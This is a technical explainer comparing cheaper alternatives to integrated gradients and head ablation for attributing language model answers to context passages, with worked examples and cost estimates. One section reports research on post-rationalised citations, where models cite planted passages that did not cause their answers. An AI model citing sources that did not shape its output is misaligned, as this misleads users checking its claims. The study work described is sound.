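# Cheaper alternatives to integrated gradients and exhaustive attention-head ablation for attributing model outputs to input context

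## What does it mean to attribute an output to its context?

A language model writes text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Often, much of that earlier text is a document that a user pasted into the prompt or that a search system fetched. Attribution methods trace an answer back to the passages that shaped it, or to the parts of the model that carried information from the document into the answer. People can use these traces to check an answer against the passages it drew on, and to find web pages where someone has planted instructions for the model.

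Two established methods can attribute an output to its context, but they take tens to thousands of extra model runs for a single answer. Integrated gradients averages the output's sensitivity to its input along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Exhaustive head ablation switches off each attention head in turn. Researchers have proposed a range of alternatives that need less computation. To judge these alternatives, we first need to define what they should agree with.

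*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses an eight-sentence recap of an American football game as an example. One sentence reports a 27-yard field goal by the kicker Neil Rackers. The next mentions two more, of 21 and 25 yards. The other sentences are mostly about touchdowns. Asked how long Rackers' shortest field goal was, the small model Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards and then listed all three distances.

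Context attribution means finding which sentences of the recap this answer depended on. Those sentences are its sources, the units that receive a score. Component localisation means finding which parts of the model carried the distances from the recap to the answer. In this example, a head in layer 19 put high weight on the numbers 27, 21 and 25, while heads in layers 6 and 25 concentrated on seemingly unrelated words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between input attribution and model component attribution. Bau Lab's interpretability course page, *Week 7*, also separates the inputs that matter from the components that compute the output. Answering one question does not answer the other. For example, knowing that the field-goal sentences mattered does not show which of a thousand heads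 processed them.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers from the broader literature on linking model text to evidence and finds no shared terminology. Most of those papers link text to whole documents or paragraphs; only 12% work with sentences and 2% with tokens.

### Sources that cause and sources that support

A citation under an answer usually means that the cited passage states what the answer states. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this corroborative attribution. A person or a program checks whether the source entails or paraphrases the statement, and the result depends only on the two texts, not on which model wrote the statement. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that led a particular model to its output, and it is defined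 by what would have happened without those sources.

Worledge and colleagues were considering training documents, so their counterfactual is a model trained without the document. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to the prompt, where the counterfactual takes far less compute because it only requires deleting the passage and running the same model again.

A sentence can cause an output without supporting it, and the reverse also happens. Suppose the model had mistaken a 12-yard touchdown pass for a field goal and answered 12 yards. A corroborative method would return nothing, because no sentence in the recap supports that answer. A contributive method would return the touchdown sentence, which is what someone debugging the error needs. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe the reverse case,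 in which a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the document did not affect the answer. They call this post-rationalisation and count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

Wallat and colleagues reported that this happens in up to 57% of citations. That is a raw rate, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026) showed in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* why raw rates need a control. They copied four words of a model's own answer into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, then ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After they put the four words into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's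 summary instead.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the citation moved for 52 of 371 statements (14.0%) on one Wikipedia-based question set, for 14.8% and 9.1% on two others, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web. Three search agents that other groups trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, showed no consistent improvement. In another version of the test, the planted passage was cited 79% to 90% of the time, but the control rate, with nothing planted, was 100%, because this version picks passages that the answer already cites elsewhere.

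So the figure of roughly one in seven, for a small model on some question sets, is more reliable than 57%. But it still describes only the citation marker. Nobody deleted the Ledger article to see whether the answer depended on it, which is the kind of test contributive attribution requires.

### The parts of the model

Deleting text to see its effect on the output requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Finding the components that used the text requires some, but only a few parts of the model matter here.

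The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed this view on toy models of at most two layers, and it has since become the common way to describe large ones. The model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines has 32 layers, and its stream holds 4,096 numbers per position.

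Attention heads move information between positions. Several heads run in parallel in each layer, and each adds its output to the stream independently of the others. A head has two halves. The query-key half decides where the head reads: it compares the current position with itself and every earlier one and produces attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one. The output-value half decides what the head writes, by passing the vectors it reads through a fixed matrix. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, lightly simplified, the output of a head at position $i$ is

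$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, $x_j$ is the residual stream at $j$ as it enters the layer, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's output-value matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves are separable. A head can therefore place a large weight on a word and still move almost nothing, if $W_{OV}$ shrinks that word's vector to near zero.

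After the heads, each layer has a feed-forward block, or MLP, made up of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream with a number, called its activation, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. The MLP works on one position at a time, so it can use information from other positions only if the heads have already moved it there.

At the top of the model, an output matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes logits as unnormalised probabilities. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the only candidates were "21", "25" and "27", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If we ignore a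 normalisation step just before the output matrix, each head and neuron adds a separate share to every logit, because the stream is a sum and the matrix is linear. A head's share excludes any effect it has through later layers that read its output.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the entire input. The recap can affect the next token only through attention heads that carry its information to that position, which is why researchers looking for components that use the context often start with attention heads.

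The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. This product becomes tiny for long responses. If a response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its probability is about 0.00003. Researchers therefore use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, about −10.5 in this example. The same calculation works for a single sentence or phrase, with the earlier part of the response held fixed.

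### Removing sources and scoring the scores

Ablating a source means removing it from the context and measuring how the probability of the original response changes. The model scores that response against the altered context rather than writing a new one, so a single run gives the probabilities of all its tokens. For a context with $d$ sources, a list $v$ of $d$ zeros and ones marks each source as removed (0) or kept (1). In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the removed source's tokens and note that a placeholder could be used instead. Either way the input is unnatural, and Bau Lab warns that the model's behaviour on such inputs may differ from normal operation.

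The simplest score, called leave-one-out, is the drop in the output's log-probability when one source is removed. Any other method also gives each source one score, and two measures have become standard for judging those scores against real ablations.

The top-k drop removes the $k$ sources that a method ranks highest, all together, and records the fall in log-probability:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{full context}) - \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{context without the top } k).$$

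Suppose the answer about Rackers has a log-probability of −2 with the full recap. One method picks the two field-goal sentences, and removing them might lower the log-probability to −9, a drop of 7, which makes the answer about 1,100 times less likely. Another method picks one field-goal sentence and one touchdown sentence, and removing those lowers it only to −5, a drop of 3, or a factor of 20. The larger drop indicates the better choice of sources. For $k=1$, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it tries removing each source individually.

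Values from different papers may not be comparable. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) computes the drop from the average log-likelihood of the response. In one of its comparisons with $k=3$, ContextCite scores 0.802, and sources picked at random score 0.107. If that average is per token, a drop of 0.802 on a 100-token response would be about 80 when summed over tokens.

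The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together, including those below rank $k$, which the top-k drop leaves out. To compute it, we draw random ablations, predict the effect of each by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and take the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities. An LDS of 1 means the predictions put all the ablations in the right order, and 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated.

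In three sentences from the recap, A mentions the 27-yard field goal, B mentions the 21- and 25-yard field goals, and C mentions a touchdown. A method gives them scores of 2, 5 and 1, respectively. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Sentences kept | Predicted effect | Measured probability of "21 yards" | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
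| B and C | 6 | 0.40 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 0.45 | 3 | 2 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.02 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 0.03 | 5 | 4 |

Four ablations are one rank out of place, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and the correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 4 / (5 \cdot 24) = 0.8$. The errors have different causes. The method scores C as helpful when it is slightly distracting, and a better score would fix this. Sentence A raises the probability of the right answer when B is present but lowers it when B is missing, because the model then sees only the 27. No single number for A can express both effects, which limits how well any additive score can do on this measure.

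Both measures work by removal. As *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) points out, a supporting sentence can therefore score near zero because the model would have given the same answer without it.

### Counting the cost

The natural unit of compute is the forward pass, one run of the model on one input. Gradient methods also need backward passes, which compute how a chosen output number responds to small changes anywhere in the model. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* puts the ratio of arithmetic operations between 1:1 and 3:1, with 2:1 typical for deep networks trained on large batches. Two is probably too high for attribution, which can skip the gradients for the model's weights that training needs. Counting passes also understates what gradient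 methods require, because it ignores the memory needed to store the forward pass's intermediate results.

Suppose a model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. The context has 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, and the response has 100 tokens. Leave-one-out over the sentences takes 50 forward passes, plus one for the intact context. Leaving out single tokens instead would take 1,000, and switching off each head once takes 1,024. One forward and one backward pass together take as much compute as three forward passes and give a gradient for every input token and every head at once, which is much of the appeal of gradients.

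The length of the response can also affect the compute needed, because each backward pass starts from a single number. One pass is enough to attribute the log-probability of the whole response, but attributing each of the 100 tokens separately takes 100 backward passes, or 201 units with the shared forward pass. The 51 runs of leave-one-out already give the effect of every sentence on every response token.

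All of this computation has to be repeated for each new answer. ContextCite, for example, fits a small linear model to the measured effects of random ablations, and has to fit a new one for each answer. In one example it used 32 ablations for a context of 98 sentences. Other methods do most of their computation once per model. AT2, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues present in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns one coefficient per attention head from ablations on a set of training examples. It then scores the sources of any new answer by combining attention weights that the model already computed while writing it.

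Which arrangement takes less compute depends on how many answers need attributing. If the one-time learning took 64,000 forward passes and saved 32 on each answer, it would break even after 2,000 answers. That would suit a service that attributes every response, but not someone investigating a single odd output. The saving also assumes that what was learned on the training examples carries over to new documents. The model has the same 1,024 heads on every prompt, but a given head may do different work on different prompts.

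## How do integrated gradients work, and what do they cost?

A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each input's contribution is exactly its value times its weight. A deep network has no fixed weight for each input, so the natural substitute is to multiply each input by its gradient. This takes one forward and one backward pass, but it can understate the contribution of an input that has already had its full effect. For example, if a sentence has raised the probability of an answer to nearly 1, a small change to that sentence may barely affect the output.

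Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients (IG) to solve this problem, which later work calls saturation. They illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the input gets a score of 0. Yet moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

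IG looks at the gradient along the whole route to the input. The route starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$. The score of input $i$ is the average gradient along this line, multiplied by the distance that the input moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, and $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient of the output $F$ with respect to input $i$ at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the line. In the example, the baseline is 0, and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output.

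In practice, a computer evaluates the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and takes the mean, an approximation called a Riemann sum. Sundararajan and colleagues take the right-hand end of each interval:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx \frac{x_i - x_i'}{m} \left[ g_i\left(\tfrac{1}{m}\right) + g_i\left(\tfrac{2}{m}\right) + \dots + g_i(1) \right].$$

With five steps, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4, so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. If we count the gradient at the corner $x = 1$ as zero, 50 steps give 0.96 and 500 steps give 0.996.

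### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could show which attribution method is right. If removing the top-scored pixels barely changes a prediction, the cause may be the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural image created by the removal. They therefore listed properties that any attribution method should have and looked for a method with all of them.

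Their sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the example above. A feature that the function does not depend on must get a score of zero. Two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores, even if they are implemented differently. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Two features with interchangeable roles and equal values must get equal scores.

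Completeness is the most useful axiom in practice. It says that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Suppose the answer about Rackers' shortest field goal has a log-probability of −2 with the recap and −12 with a blank recap. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 10, so a sentence with a score of 6 accounts for 60% of the rise. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. To check the approximation, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with the measured difference and adding steps if the two disagree.

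IG scores can add up to the correct total and still differ from the effect of removing each source. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the output is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Removing either sentence leaves the output at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are 0, while IG gives each sentence 0.5. The leave-one-out scores are better for checking whether deleting one sentence would change the answer, but the IG scores are more useful for finding the passages that contributed to it.

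The axioms also leave some choices open. Any route that moves steadily from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness and linearity, and the straight line is the only single route that also treats interchangeable features equally. Averaging over many routes can satisfy the same axioms but give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a method from economics that switches features on one at a time, in every possible order, gives each feature half. They concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof singling out IG fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

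### From pixels to sentences

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word can't be halved, so for text IG works on embeddings, the tokens' vectors before the first layer. The line runs from baseline vectors to the actual tokens' vectors. To attribute an answer to a document, we can move only the document's vectors and hold the question and the response fixed.

Integrated gradients give a score to every number in every token's vector. With 1,000 context tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, that is about 4.1 million scores. Adding up a token's scores gives a score for the token, and adding up the token scores in a sentence gives a score for the sentence. These sums preserve completeness. Some researchers instead take the length of each token's vector of scores, which is never negative. If a token had just two scores, 3 and −3, its sum would be 0 but its length would be about 4.2. With lengths, the scores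 no longer add up to the change in output, and we cannot tell whether a token made the answer more or less likely.

The choice of baseline matters because every IG score is relative to it. In the one-input example, the score for $x = 2$ is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture, which is a valid input that shows no object. For text, they use vectors of zeros, which don't correspond to any token. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents the least possible importance.

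Bau Lab lists other options, including padding tokens, the average embedding and random text, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. The scores compare the recap with no recap if the baseline is padding, and with some other document if it is unrelated text. Averaging over several baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then add up to the output minus the mean output of the baselines. Using ten baselines takes ten times as much compute as using one.

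Even with a sensible baseline, most points on the line match no real text. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examines these points in the small model LLaMA-3.2 1B. In its example, the model predicts that a person is "liberal", and a plain gradient highlights the earlier word "Columbia". IG with a zero baseline instead gives large scores to the earliest tokens and obscures "Columbia".

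Liu and colleagues traced this to the start of the path. At $\alpha \approx 0.01$ the input is almost blank, and the gradient concentrates on the first few positions, regardless of which words are there. They attribute this to attention sinks, early tokens that heads attend to heavily regardless of their meaning. The gradients near the baseline are also large, so they dominate the average. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

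To see how much this matters, they ranked tokens by several methods, replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% with zero vectors, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next word fell. They tested six models on two tasks, predicting the last word of a story and translating from German, with 1,000 passages per task. IG with 20 steps did clearly worse than input times gradient in six of the twelve model-task combinations, about the same in five, and better in one, translation with Gemma-3 4B. That advantage disappeared when they replaced the top-ranked tokens with padding tokens instead of zero vectors.

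These results are evidence against IG with a zero baseline, especially since replacing tokens with zeros should favor a method that measures everything relative to zeros. But Liu and colleagues ranked tokens by the length of the score vector, so the test does not show how well the summed scores would have done. They also tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters.

### The cost on a 50-sentence context

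Each step on the path takes one forward and one backward pass, or about three forward passes by the usual rule of thumb. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. For a translation system they used 100 to 1,000, because the network was highly nonlinear. In the standing example, with a response of 100 tokens, the costs in forward passes are:

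| Steps | Whole response at once | Each response token separately |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 6,000 |
| 50 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 300 | 900 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |

At 50 steps, attributing the whole response with integrated gradients (IG) takes about three times as much computation as leave-one-out over the sentences. IG takes less computation for single tokens, because leave-one-out then needs about 1,000 forward passes, while IG still needs only 150 to score every token. So IG saves computation only when the attribution must be finer than sentences, or when the context has many more sentences than the path has steps.

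Much of the computation in the last column is avoidable. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a common practice of scoring the context separately for each response token and adding up the results. Because IG is linear, this sum equals the result of a single run on the whole response, provided that IG is applied to log-probabilities with the same baseline and path throughout. The additional 14,850 forward passes provide only the breakdown by response token. Reusing one forward pass at each step for all 100 tokens keeps that breakdown and lowers the total from 15,000 to about 10,050.

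Skipping the gradients for the model's weights can lower these figures further. With those gradients switched off, Liu and colleagues timed a backward pass at 0.027 seconds and a forward pass at 0.069 seconds, so 50 steps would take about as long as 70 forward passes. This is one measurement on a short translation prompt, and the ratio may differ for longer inputs.

Memory is a separate constraint. In an ordinary forward pass, the model can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. A backward pass uses them again, so the computer must keep them for every layer and position. If each of the 32 layers has 14,000 neurons and each activation takes two bytes, the neuron activations take about 0.9 megabytes per token, or roughly 1 gigabyte for the standing example. For a context of 100,000 tokens they would take about 90 gigabytes, more than many accelerator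 cards hold, before counting anything from the attention heads.

Memory use stays the same for any number of steps if they run one after another, but running them in parallel to save time multiplies it. Discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass saves memory but requires more computation. Time per step also grows with context length, because the work of comparing every position with every earlier one grows with the square of that length. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) calls the compute and memory needs of attribution methods a critical bottleneck for long contexts.

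### Choosing better steps and paths

In the one-input example, every step beyond $x = 1$ is wasted, because the output has stopped changing. Similarly, *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) reports that an image classifier's confidence builds up over a small stretch of the path, and proposes placing more steps there and fewer elsewhere.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, locate this stretch with 50 forward passes along the path, then place 50 gradient steps according to how fast the output rises. In one example, 31 of the 50 steps fell in the first fifth of the path. They also weight each gradient by how fast the output is rising at that point, which changes what the method computes. For this weighted score, they show an image where 50 steps placed this way match 600 evenly spaced ones. That would reduce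 the computation from 1,800 forward passes to about 200, including the 50 used to find the stretch.

Plain IG gained much less from better placement. Walker and colleagues tested it by deleting the highest-scored pixels first and tracking the classifier's confidence, where a lower result is better. Better placement improved plain IG from 0.167 to 0.146, while the weighted score reached 0.135 even with evenly spaced steps and 0.110 with well-placed ones. Most of the improvement came from changing the score. However, the weighted scores no longer add up to the change in output, so completeness can no longer serve as a check. In the one-input example, the formula gives 2 although the output rose by 1. Walker and colleagues nevertheless argue that their method keeps IG's axioms.

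Other methods change the route. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) aims to reduce noise in the scores by moving only some of the pixels at each step, choosing them as it goes. As with IG, the number of computations grows with the number of steps. Each step depends on the last, so the steps for one input cannot run in parallel and the method may take longer. For text, Bau Lab describes a variant called UDIG that follows a curved route close to the embeddings of real words. It reports better results for UDIG than for standard IG on sentiment and question-answering tasks, but rates the method as slow.

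It is unclear whether the image methods would help with language models. They add steps where the output changes fastest, which was often near the baseline for Walker and colleagues' images, and Liu and colleagues found the worst distortions in text there too. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages IG over many baselines along the line, which is equivalent to weighting each gradient by a factor that grows from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input. This should reduce distortions near a blank input. But when the baselines are spread evenly, the one-input example gets a score of only 0.25, because the gradients that produce the score also lie near the baseline. The missing 0.75 is the average output along the path minus the output at the baseline.

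All of these methods still need several gradients per answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies IG to neurons in just ten steps, moving each neuron from its activation on one prompt to its activation on another. Even that takes about as much compute as 30 forward passes, by the rule of thumb.

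## Can a single backward pass replace integrated gradients?

Integrated gradients (IG) with one step and a baseline of zeros reduces to the input multiplied by its gradient. This score, gradient times input, takes one forward and one backward pass, which is about as much compute as three forward passes. IG with 50 steps takes as much as 150. For each token, we multiply every number in its embedding by the matching number in the gradient and add the products. Gradient norm, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared with AT2, uses only the length of the token's gradient vector. If a token had the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.4), gradient times input would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and gradient norm would be 0.5.

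Gradient norm measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the token's vector, but not whether the output would rise or fall. Gradient times input gives a signed estimate of the effect of shrinking the token's vector to zero, assuming the output keeps changing at its current rate throughout.

Saturation breaks that assumption. In the earlier example of two sentences that state the same fact, both sentences have zero gradient and so score zero, while IG gives each 0.5. Gradients also shrink at the output as the model becomes more confident in a token. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the model writes "21" with probability 0.99 and a filler word with probability 0.5, these derivatives are 0.01 and 0.5. In a gradient of the whole response, the filler word counts 50 times as much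 as the number we want to explain.

Gradients of other quantities may work better than the gradient of a single token's probability. Liu and colleagues propose using gradients of the whole predicted distribution and of the model's uncertainty, which beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 model-task combinations. Those tests scored one next word at a time, so they avoid the problem of summing over confident and unconfident tokens.

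### Computing gradients only where the context mattered

One way around that problem is to attribute response tokens separately, but only those that the context affected. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this with a method called MIRAGE. It runs the model on the response twice, with and without the retrieved documents, and compares the two next-token distributions at each position $i$:

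$$m_i = \text{KL}(P^i_{\text{ctx}} \,\|\, P^i_{\text{no-ctx}}).$$

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. Suppose the recap raises the probability of "21" from 0.02 to 0.6 and that of "yards" from 0.97 to 0.98. If we group all other tokens together, the divergences are about 1.7 and 0.002. MIRAGE keeps tokens whose score is at least one standard deviation above the response's average, or above a threshold tuned on human annotations.

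For each response token it keeps, MIRAGE finds the token that the model would have preferred without the documents. It then takes the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' probabilities and computes its norm for every context token. The three context tokens with the largest norms, or the top 5%, determine which documents to cite. MIRAGE ranks context tokens separately for each response token, so it does not matter that a confident response token has small gradients overall.

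If 15 of 100 response tokens pass the threshold, MIRAGE takes two forward and 15 backward passes, about as much compute as 32 forward passes. Attributing all 100 tokens separately takes as much as 201. The formula in *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure for MIRAGE, 202 forward passes for 50 context sentences. But that formula depends on the number of sentences, whereas the procedure Qi and colleagues describe needs one backward pass per selected response token.

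Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on 1,144 examples in five languages, where annotators had marked whether each document supported the answer. MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 83.4% of the time without tuning and 86.7% with it. A separate 11-billion-parameter model that checks whether one text implies another reached 84.2% with machine translation. This agreement is supporting evidence, and Qi and colleagues say they did not aim to show which method is most faithful to the model. Li and colleagues also compared top-ranked sentences with annotated ones, and found that removing each sentence in turn was about 10.7% more accurate on average than MIRAGE and their other baselines. Neither comparison included IG.

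MIRAGE can miss a context-dependent token when the information already appears earlier in the response. For example, the answer about Rackers contains "21" twice. The model can copy the second "21" from its own first sentence, so removing the recap may barely change the prediction.

### Changing the backward rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) addresses saturation by changing the backward pass. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, LRP starts with the logit of the predicted token and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn, so that the shares in every layer add up to the logit. Each type of operation has its own rule for passing shares back. At an activation function, which turns one number into another, the identity rule passes the share back unchanged.

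*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows how to compute this as gradient times input with a modified gradient:

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z.$$

Here $z$ is the output, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\widetilde{\nabla}_x z$ is the gradient from an ordinary backward pass with different local slopes at activation functions, attention and normalisation. For an activation function with input $a$ and output $h$, the identity rule amounts to replacing the derivative with the slope $h/a$. If we treat the saturated curve from the IG example as an activation function, its derivative at 2 is 0, but $h/a$ is 1/2. Multiplying 1/2 by the input, 2, gives 1, which is the exact IG score.

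Normalisation causes a different problem. Most language models rescale the vector before each attention or MLP block, which makes the result almost independent of the vector's overall size. For example, a simplified version divides (3, 4) by its length of 5, giving (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the first output is (0.128, −0.096), so gradient times input attributes 0.384 and −0.384 to the two inputs. These add up to 0, although the output is 0.6. Treating the divisor as a constant gives 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

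Softmax can saturate in attention. If a head scores two tokens at 4.6 and 0, the first gets an attention weight of about 0.99. Gradient times input assigns only about 0.05 to the two scores, because small changes to them would barely affect the weight. The head then multiplies this weight by a vector, and gradient times input counts the product twice by assigning all of it to each factor.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) has its own rules for softmax and normalisation that preserve total relevance. Early versions of LRP for transformers changed the rules only inside the attention blocks and did not pass relevance through the MLPs. A single AttnLRP pass returns a signed score for each component of every token's embedding and for intermediate neurons. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads, and a variant named RelP scores neurons.

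The shares add up to the output by construction, but *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that they can differ from the effects of removing text.

### Measuring a ranking by deletion

Two related measures, RISE and MAS, have become common for comparing these methods on long responses. RISE removes the highest-scored tokens first and tracks how quickly the model's score for its original response falls. The version used in the comparisons below masks another 5% of the input tokens at each of 20 steps. It rescales the response's score to be 1 for the full input and 0 for the fully masked input, then reports the area under the resulting curve. A low area means the method ranked the important tokens near the top.

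With four steps, for example, a ranking that gives scores of 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 has an area of 0.2. A ranking that puts the important tokens later might give 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, with an area of 0.575. Unlike the top-k drop, RISE needs no choice of $k$, but because of the rescaling it does not measure the context's total effect on the response.

MAS also tests the size of the attribution scores. At each step, it compares the response's score with the share of the attribution that remains on unmasked tokens, and adds the difference as a penalty. If 70%, 30%, 10% and 0% of the attribution remained after the four steps of the first ranking, the penalties would be 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which would raise the area from 0.2 to 0.4. So a method can order the tokens well and still have a poor MAS if it spreads its scores too evenly.

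### FlashTrace follows the reasoning back to the prompt

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and the answer then depends mostly on those tokens. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a retrieval example in which the reasoning's share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. The top-ranked tenth of input tokens contained 26% of the key tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10% when it reasoned first.

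Their method, FlashTrace, starts from the answer and then traces the important reasoning tokens back to the prompt:

1. Run the model once on the prompt, reasoning and answer, keeping each layer's activations and attention weights.
2. In each layer, add up the vectors of all the answer tokens to get one target vector $Y$.
3. For each earlier token $j$, add up the attention weights that the answer tokens place on it. Multiply the total by the vector that the head writes when it reads $j$. The result, $Z_j$, is the token's contribution to all the answer tokens together.
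4. Score the token by how much $Y$ would shrink without that contribution, normalise the scores within the layer, and add them up over heads and layers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the reasoning tokens as the target, weighting each by the score it has just received. Scale the prompt's new scores by the share of the first round that went to the reasoning, and add them to its first scores.

If the first round gives 0.2 to the prompt and 0.8 to the reasoning, and the second gives a certain sentence 0.3, that sentence gains $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$. The score in step 4 is

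$$\max(0,\ \|Y\|_1 - \|Y - Z_j\|_1),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries.

Step 3 saves most of the computation. The vector that a head writes for token $j$ is the same whichever token reads it, so in the earlier notation

$$\sum_i a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} = \Big(\sum_i a_{ij}\Big)\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

With 5,000 target tokens, FlashTrace computes one vector for each source token instead of 5,000. It needs no gradients. Pan and colleagues estimate that each round takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so the initial run and two rounds take roughly three forward passes, the same as gradient times input.

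With this shortcut, the scores measure how much of a token's information reaches the target, not its causal effect, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. The scores are never negative, and if a token pushes two answer tokens in opposite directions, its contributions can cancel out in the sum. FlashTrace also treats the attention weights as fixed, so if the word "shortest" in the question directed a head to the 21-yard field goal, "shortest" would get no credit for that. Pan and colleagues also found that the scores spread thinly when many tokens each contribute a little, and that formatting tokens sometimes rank too high.

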